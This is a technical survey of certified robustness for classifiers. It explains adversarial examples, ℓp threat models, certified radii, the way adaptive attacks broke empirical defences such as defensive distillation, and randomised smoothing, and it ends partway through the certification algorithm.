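# Drawbacks of certified robustness methods and how narrowing the certification problem addresses them

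## What adversarial examples are and what a certificate proves

Certified robustness is machine learning research that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's prediction. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The common methods all have practical drawbacks. For example, some take a long time to run, and some give a guarantee that holds only with high probability. One response is to prove less, such as by guaranteeing that small changes cannot alter a spam filter's predictions on spam, but not on ordinary mail.

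Adversarial examples are older than the current generation of neural networks. According to a taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups demonstrated them in 2004 against linear classifiers like those used in spam filters. In 2013, two other groups independently found an effective way to generate them with gradient optimisation that worked on both neural networks and linear models.

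### An image case and an email case

The best-known image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value by 0.007 in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. GoogLeNet, the neural network under attack, converts image files to real numbers, and on that scale 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit file can record, so a viewer sees no difference. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda and the altered copy as a gibbon (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

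Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is cheap. The attacker computes how the network's training loss $J$ responds to each pixel, keeps only the sign of each response, and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Very simple models fail too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images. Adversarial changes with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still easily read the altered digits.

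One explanation for adversarial examples is that many tiny changes add up. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, then moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel moves further. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a classifier can cope well with noise and still be easy to attack. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and weights of equal magnitude, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically shifts the score by $\epsilon m \sqrt{784}$, which is 28 times smaller than the worst-case shift.

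Outside image recognition, the attacker's motive is usually clearer. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, gives the example of someone trying to get a phishing email past a spam filter. One old trick, the "good word" attack, is to append words that make the email look legitimate. Similarly, malware writers alter the bytes of a malicious file until a detector classifies it as harmless.

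### Measuring a change

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$, so the classifier receives $x + \delta$. A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or no access beyond submitting inputs and seeing the results. Threat models usually restrict the allowed changes by limiting the size of $\delta$. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) use a typical threat model in which the attacker knows the classifier completely and may change each input value by at most $\epsilon$. They acknowledge that this limit is a stand-in for "imperceptible",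 which is hard to define formally.

Size can mean several things, and the differences matter for everything that follows. The ℓp norms are a family of measures,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(|\delta_1|^p + \dots + |\delta_d|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

of which three do most of the work. The ℓ1 norm sums the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm (the limit as $p$ grows) is the largest single change. Take the MNIST attack above and suppose it moves all 784 pixels by 0.25. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.25, its ℓ2 size is 7 and its ℓ1 size is 196. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 therefore permits the faint change to the whole image and forbids the single flipped pixel, while an ℓ1 limit of 2 does the reverse.

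For malware, an ℓ1 guarantee can be stated as a number of bytes that an attacker may change. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, used Malimg, a dataset that represents malware files as 512 × 512 images with one pixel per byte. They scale each pixel to lie between 0 and 1, so changing one byte adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 size of the perturbation, and a guarantee up to ℓ1 size $r$ covers arbitrary changes to up to $r$ bytes. They acknowledge that this is mostly an illustration, because a malware author can reorder unrelated instructions, which barely changes what the program does but changes many bytes.

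### The certificate

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the classifier assigns to $x$. A certificate for $x$ with radius $r$ is a proof that

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < r.$$

The points $x+\delta$ that satisfy the condition form a ball around $x$ in the chosen norm, and its radius $r$ is called the certified radius. Because the certificate covers every point in the ball, the threat model needs to limit only the size of the perturbation, not the attacker's knowledge or skill.

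A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of radius at least $r$. For example, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with a clean accuracy of 95.8% and proved that no attack limited to ℓ∞ size 0.1 could raise its error above 35%, so its certified accuracy at that radius is at least 65%.

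A certificate does not prove that a prediction is correct. A filter that labels every message as spam has an infinite certified radius everywhere because its answer never changes, but it is useless. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correct predictions, but that requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for new mail. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and that an input an attacker has already altered can have a certificate of its own.

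Their objection is correct, but the guarantee is more useful than it might suggest. Suppose an attacker can make changes of size less than $\epsilon$, and the operator of a filter receives a message with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. The original message must lie inside the certified ball around the received one, so the filter gives both the same label and the attacker has gained nothing. That label is still wrong if the filter would have misclassified the original. If the certified radius is smaller than $\epsilon$, the operator can't tell whether the attacker has changed the label.

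The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the ball, where the prediction may stay the same far beyond the boundary or change just past it. These inputs include changes that people consider minor but that are large in the chosen norm. Cullen and colleagues give rotated and shifted images as examples that ordinary ℓp threat models are unlikely to cover.

### The linear classifier in full

For a linear classifier the largest valid radius has an exact formula. Let the score be $g(x) = w^\top x + b$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and let the classifier predict "spam" when the score is positive. A perturbation changes the score to

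$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + w^\top \delta,$$

so the attacker wants $w^\top\delta$ to be as negative as possible within the size limit. The dual norm measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can move a linear function:

$$\|w\|_{p,*} = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le 1} w^\top \delta.$$

A perturbation of size $\|\delta\|_p$ can therefore lower the score by at most $\|w\|_{p,*}\,\|\delta\|_p$. The score stays positive as long as this is less than $g(x)$, which gives the radius

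$$r_p(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_{p,*}}.$$

Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best by putting the entire change into the input value with the largest weight, so the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every input value by the full amount and the effects add up, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best direction is along the weight vector, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

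A toy spam filter with weights $(3, -4)$ and $b = 0$ takes two inputs, the frequency of a suspicious word and the frequency of an ordinary one. A message with frequencies $(2, 1)$ has the score $3 \cdot 2 - 4 \cdot 1 = 2$, and the filter marks it as spam.

| Norm limiting the attacker | Dual norm of the weights | Certified radius | Nearest message with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (2, 1.5) |
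| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (1.76, 1.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (1.714, 1.286) |

None of the radii could be larger, because the last column gives, for each one, a message at exactly that distance that gets through the filter. In the ℓ1 row, the attacker leaves the suspicious word alone and only adds more of the ordinary one, which is the good-word attack. Each radius is measured in a different norm, so the table doesn't show that the filter is safest against ℓ1 attackers. For example, moving both frequencies by 0.28 has ℓ1 size 0.56, which is outside the ℓ1 ball but inside the ℓ∞ ball.

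Certification is difficult for a neural network because the gradient of its score varies with the input. Replacing $w$ with the gradient at $x$ gives an estimate but doesn't prove a bound. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that some defences flattened the gradient at the training points while the score curved sharply nearby, and stronger attacks exploited this curvature. A valid bound needs the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in the ball, which is intractable to compute exactly in general.

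A coarser substitute is the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For the linear score it is exactly $\|w\|_{p,*}$. With several classes the relevant score is the margin $m(x)$, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the general version, where $\mathrm{Lip}_p(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of class scores with the ℓp norm on both sides:

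$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{m(x)}{2^{1-1/p}\,\mathrm{Lip}_p(f)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{the prediction does not change.}$$

The factor $2^{1-1/p}$ is there because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. It equals 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

### Attacks and certificates bound robustness from opposite sides

Every input has a true robust radius $r^*$, the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For most networks nobody can compute $r^*$, but attacks and certificates can bound it. A successful attack at distance $d$ shows that $r^* \le d$, and a certificate of radius $r$ shows that $r \le r^*$.

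In the toy filter, the true safe radius under an ℓ2 limit is 0.4, but a weak attack can overestimate it and a loose certificate can underestimate it. An attacker who only cuts the suspicious word lowers the score by 3 per unit and succeeds at distance 2/3, so someone who knew only of this attack might believe that the message is safe up to 0.667. An analyst who bounds the sensitivity by 7, the sum of the absolute weights, instead of the correct value of 5, gets a valid but weak certificate with a radius of 0.286.

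Over a whole test set, certified accuracy is likewise a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound. (The bounds are reversed in papers that use loss, such as Raghunathan and colleagues', where an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a certificate gives an upper bound.) A wide gap between the two bounds could come from a weak attack, which overstates the classifier's safety, or a loose proof, which understates it.

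### Three families of method and their drawbacks

The survey *SoK* (2020) separates verification, which finds a certified lower bound on the robustness of a given network, from robust training, which is meant to raise that bound. Most of the methods fall into three families.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority vote, and computes a certified radius from the size of the majority. It works with almost any network, but it usually needs thousands of evaluations per input.

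Bound propagation passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer to compute limits on every possible output. Exact verification splits the problem into smaller cases until it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

Lipschitz-bounded networks use layers designed to keep the Lipschitz constant below a known value. The formula above then gives the certificate almost directly from the margin.

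Pfrommer, who argues for certifying only the class an attacker wants to escape, names four drawbacks of the conventional methods. Nondeterminism affects randomised smoothing, whose certificates depend on random samples, so each has some small chance of being false. Slow execution is also mainly a problem for smoothing, which has to classify many noisy copies of each input, although verification can be slow as well. Poor scaling affects bound propagation and exact verification above all, since the work grows steeply with the size of the network. The restriction to a single norm mainly affects Lipschitz-bounded networks, because their designers build the layers around one norm. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, the radii derived for other norms scale poorly when the input has many dimensions.

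## Why empirical defences keep being broken

An empirical defence is one that people judge only by the attacks they have tried on it. Many such defences looked strong at publication but lost most of their measured accuracy under more careful attacks. An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and it can fail to find one even when many exist.

### Projected gradient descent

Attackers usually treat the search as an optimisation problem. Take an input $x$ with true label $y$, and a loss $L$ that is large when the classifier gets the input wrong. The attacker looks for

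$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step towards this maximum. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the default attack, takes many small ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works like this:

1. Start at $x$, or at a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
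4. If any value is now further than $\epsilon$ from where it began, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

PGD works as intended on the toy spam filter with weights $(3, -4)$. The message $(2, 1)$ has a score of 2, and the loss rises as the score falls, so each step lowers the first value and raises the second. With a step of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3, the message moves to $(1.9, 1.1)$, $(1.8, 1.2)$ and $(1.7, 1.3)$. Its score drops to 1.3, then 0.6, then −0.1, which gets it through the filter. A fourth step would exceed the limit, and the projection would bring the message back to $(1.7, 1.3)$.

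In a neural network, PGD can get stuck on a local peak or run out of steps before it reaches the maximum.

It's easy to make PGD fail without making the classifier any safer. Multiplying the toy filter's weights by 1000 preserves the sign of every score, so every message keeps its label, but the message's score is now 2000. The usual logistic loss has a gradient proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the filter assigns to spam. At this score, $1-p$ is about $e^{-2000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. If PGD starts at the original message, it never moves, and the message appears to be safe at any $\epsilon$. The certificate from the previous section is still 2000/7000, or 0.286, because the score and the weights grow by the same factor.

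The same thing happens in real networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network that classified 81.3% of unperturbed images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A refined version of PGD with the standard loss reduced this accuracy only to 79.7%, while other attacks of the same size reduced it to 40.2%. The network's scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

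Defensive distillation, an early defence, failed for this reason. It trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network produces. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, and attributed the gain to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. That explanation was probably right, but small gradients only protect against attackers who use them unchanged. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, noticed that distillation had inflated the inputs to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They shrank those inputs and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. On MNIST, the modified attack made the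 network output a class of their choice for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The three new attacks in their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

### Gradient masking

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients from attackers without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven of the nine relied on masking. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven defences completely and one partially, under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

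They distinguish three ways in which a defence's design can hide the gradient.

**Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no usable derivative, such as rounding, or from numerically unstable arithmetic. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so gradient methods get no useful gradient. Its designers trained the network against an attack they built for such inputs and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. A proper evaluation runs the defence unchanged but replaces the step that lacks a usable derivative with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 30%.

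**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the network or its input. A gradient from one random draw can be wrong for the next, so an attack that uses a single draw can fail. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures before classifying them. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over many draws reduced accuracy to 0%.

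**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence feeds an output back through a network many times. The computation behaves like a very deep network, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows far too large. Evaluators can compute the gradient through a simple stand-in for the long computation, or rewrite the problem in variables where the gradient stays usable. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones before classification, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in to reduce this to 9%.

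Masking often leaves traces in a defence's own results. A one-step attack may beat a many-step attack, or an attack without gradients may beat one with them. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. Accuracy may stay steady as $\epsilon$ grows, or stay above zero even when perturbations are unlimited in size. Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the checklist can't be conclusive because the signs don't cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

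### Adaptive attacks

The obvious remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To see whether this testing had produced better defences, they attacked thirteen recent ones from three top conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, which suggests that the designers could have found the same weaknesses.

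One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's scores jump when the input changes slightly. Its designers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) for a version also trained on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smooths out the jumps.

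Another defence combined many classifiers through an error-correcting code, and had a reported accuracy of 57% at a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. Its designers should have doubted the second figure, because on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then be right on more than about a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set. The designers instead cited the fall in accuracy as evidence that they weren't masking gradients. The reported accuracies were too high because a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps, used a better loss and restarted the attack several times, and accuracy dropped below 5%.

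Defences that try to detect adversarial examples can also fail, because an attacker can avoid the traits they look for. One detector, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, flagged inputs whose class scores shifted too much under random noise. Standard attacks tend to produce examples that either lie unusually close to the boundary between classes or are classified with unusually high confidence, and the detector picked up both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for inputs whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, accounting for the noise as they searched. The detector caught none of these, although it flagged some harmless images.

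No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The paper refutes the published measurements, but says the ideas behind the defences might still have some merit.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein took almost the opposite approach, automating as much as they could. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of $2\epsilon$, halve the step when too few recent moves have raised the loss, and resume from the best point so far. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change if all the scores are multiplied by 1000. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest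 perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models without a random component had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, and 13 of them were lower by more than ten percentage points. The ranking changed as well. Among the 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two with the highest reported accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%. An adversarially trained model from 2017 had a reported accuracy of only 47.0%, but it kept 44.0% and so was more robust than either.

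AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It left a k-winners-take-all model with 18.5% accuracy, while a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero on a version of the same defence. On the first model, FAB alone had no effect and the gradient-free Square Attack did best, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its score seems best read as an upper bound on robustness that is usually, but not always, fairly tight.

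RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. It listed more than 120 models in 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It also gives the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, in case someone has found a stronger attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

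Evaluation is still uneven. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, criticise mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Some shortcuts have little effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and shortens the attacks to save computation, which makes its scores about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard. Other shortcuts distort results much more, as happened with diffusion purification, a descendant of PixelDefend that uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found that the method's apparent robustness came partly from flawed gradients through the random cleaning process and from testing only a single cleaning run. Athalye and colleagues had described much the same mistakes in 2018.

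### Why adversarial training has lasted

Adversarial training is the main exception. In the form that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it attacks each training image with PGD and trains the network to classify the result correctly. Formally, it chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

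with PGD standing in for the inner maximum.

Athalye and colleagues attacked adversarial training in 2018 and could not disprove its claims. They measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. Two years later, Croce and Hein measured 44.0%, which is only slightly lower. Adversarial training doesn't add any rounding, randomness or long computation that would hide the gradient, so the gradient is still useful to an attacker and a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness.

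Madry and colleagues also argue, but do not prove, that stronger gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were concentrated in a narrow range. If much higher maxima exist, gradient methods rarely find them, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other attacks that use only gradients. The argument is weaker for attacks that don't use gradients, although those did worse than PGD on the researchers' best models.

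The method depends on a strong attack during training. Ten steps of PGD require ten gradient computations before each update of the weights, so training with a single step is much faster, but it can fail. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, at 8/255. About halfway through, the network's accuracy against many-step attacks collapsed to nearly zero while its accuracy against the one-step attack rose sharply. The network had learned to resist only the attack used in training, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

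Adding a second defence can backfire for a similar reason. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training ended up at 30%, well below adversarial training alone, because the designers trained against an attack that the encoding had already weakened. Variants of adversarial training aren't automatically safe. *Auto-ART* also describes work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a well-established variant, masks gradients under certain training settings.

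Even the defences that have lasted don't solve the problem. In Croce and Hein's evaluation at 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model, which used adversarial training and extra data, classified 89.7% of clean images correctly, but only 59.5% of attacked ones. For roughly three images in ten, an attacker could turn a correct answer into a wrong one by changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range.

### Are certified models more robust?

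It is tempting to conclude from this history that empirical defences fail and that certified models are therefore the robust ones. Neither part follows.

Published evaluations were often poor. Even many failed attacks don't prove that a defence is robust, since one successful attack would refute the claim, and designers have little incentive to break their own work, so a proof is worth having. But the counts of broken defences are not failure rates for empirical defences in general, because the 2018 study covered one conference and Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas. In the larger AutoAttack evaluation, 36 of the 49 models stayed within ten percentage points of their published accuracy, so although those published figures were too optimistic, most of the robustness remained.

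A certificate also doesn't show how a model compares with one that has no certificate. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's evaluation was a certified one. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, it kept 93.96% accuracy under attack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The results are different on harder datasets.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with several kinds of certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss. They attacked every model with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 36/255 in ℓ2, the best certified method's error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training's on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack.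 On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks was again the exception, with the best certified method slightly more robust. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* also reports that certified defences have worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than empirical ones.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the gap to how loose the bound is. The bound includes outputs that no real perturbation could produce, so training guards against attacks that don't exist. They found larger gaps when $\epsilon$ was larger, when the classes were closer together, and when the allowed perturbations included the most direct route to another class.

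This comparison tests both kinds of model with known attacks, and such tests have often been wrong. An adversarially trained model might have undiscovered weaknesses, whereas a certificate limits how far a certified model's accuracy can fall under attack. Still, adversarially trained models have lost only a few points to better attacks over the years, and it would take an unusually good new attack to close a gap of 15.

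De Palma and colleagues raised the more serious challenge when they found that the result depends on perturbation size. They trained a seven-layer network for 160 passes through the data, using either ten-step PGD or interval bound propagation, which needs the least compute of any form of certified training.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | PGD training: accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified training: accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified training: certified accuracy |
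|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.1% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.1% | 21.7% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 15.1% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 6.2% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Certified training does better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, but at 16/255 the difference is within the statistical uncertainty of the five runs. The 24/255 result seems to conflict with the finding that larger perturbations widen the gap in favour of adversarial training, although De Bartolomeis and colleagues showed that mainly for ℓ2 attacks and a different certified method. De Palma and colleagues also point out that the appendix of the 2023 study contains some results like their own.

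The certified network beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, but its accuracy there is low. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% under any attack, and the certified network scores less than seven points above that. At 8/255, where both networks are more useful, adversarial training wins by more than ten points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, adversarial training wins even at 24/255.

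The certified network's accuracy under attack is within half a point of its certified accuracy in every row, so better attacks could barely reduce it. The same bounds certify none of the PGD-trained network's predictions, although a tighter method might certify some. At 8/255, a user has to choose between the PGD-trained network's 40.1% accuracy against the attacks known today and the certified network's 29.0% against any attack within the limit.

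## Nondeterministic certificates from randomised smoothing

Interval bound propagation, which produced the certified accuracies in the last comparison, has to compute bounds for every layer of the network. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs on a random sample of noisy inputs.

### The smoothed classifier

Take any classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever class $f$ is most likely to assign to a noisy copy of the input:

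$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for each input value. The certificate applies to $g$, not $f$, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$.

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction of $g$ stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

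$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.841) \approx 1$. If $f$ classifies 80% of noisy copies as one class and 15% as another, the radius is $0.94\sigma$. Someone who knows only the 80% can assume the runner-up gets all the remaining 20%. The formula then simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which gives a radius of $0.84\sigma$.

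The idea is slightly older. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took it from research on data privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a randomised algorithm. Applied to pixels instead of records, the same mathematics limits how much an attacker can affect a noisy classifier by changing a few pixels. Their method produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but its radii were smaller than necessary, as were those from a later proof by Li and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues derived the largest radius provable from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

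More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy was only 44%, but 12% of images had a correct prediction and a certificate at radius 3. The theorem holds for any $f$, but a network trained only on clean images will usually misclassify noisy ones and get no useful certificate, so Cohen and colleagues also added noise to the training images.

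### Why the theorem holds

Suppose the only classes are spam and ordinary mail, and $f$ classifies 80% of the noisy copies of $x$ as spam. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and an attacker who adds $\delta$ shifts the cloud. The original and shifted clouds overlap, so if $f$ classifies most of the original cloud as spam, it must also classify a good part of the shifted one as spam.

The proof finds the worst case. Among all classifiers that label 80% of the original cloud as spam, which one labels the least of the shifted cloud as spam? It should spend its 20% of ordinary mail on the points that the shift makes most common relative to the original cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, shows that this is the best strategy. For two Gaussian clouds, those points are everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, so the worst case is a linear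 classifier. It labels a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the shifted cloud as spam. With $p_A = 0.8$, a shift of $0.5\sigma$ reduces this share from 80% to 63%, and a shift of $0.84\sigma$ reduces it to 50%, where the majority can change.

The theorem's worst case is a linear classifier, so the certified radius is exact for linear classifiers. In the toy spam filter, the message $(2, 1)$ has a score of 2 and the weights have an ℓ2 norm of 5. Noise with $\sigma = 0.4$ gives the score a standard deviation of $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, so the score stays positive with probability $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. The certified radius is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, which equals the distance to the boundary. Any other value of $\sigma$ gives the same radius.

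On other classifiers, the radius can be far too small. For example, suppose the input is a single number, $\sigma = 1$, and $f$ returns "ordinary" within 0.613 of zero and "spam" everywhere else. At zero, 54% of noisy copies fall in the spam region, and the share is higher at every other input. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "spam" for every possible input, but its certified radius at zero is only 0.1.

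Smoothing also fits the Lipschitz framework from the first section, because the noise gives the smoothed classifier a useful Lipschitz bound, which an ordinary network lacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks that are certifiable by design, points out that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, regardless of the base classifier. The gap between two classes' values then has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by this constant gives $R$.

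### The certification algorithm

The theorem needs $p_A$, but for a neural network there is no formula for it, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most common class.
2. Classify a large number $n$ of new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many of them, $k$, fall into that class.
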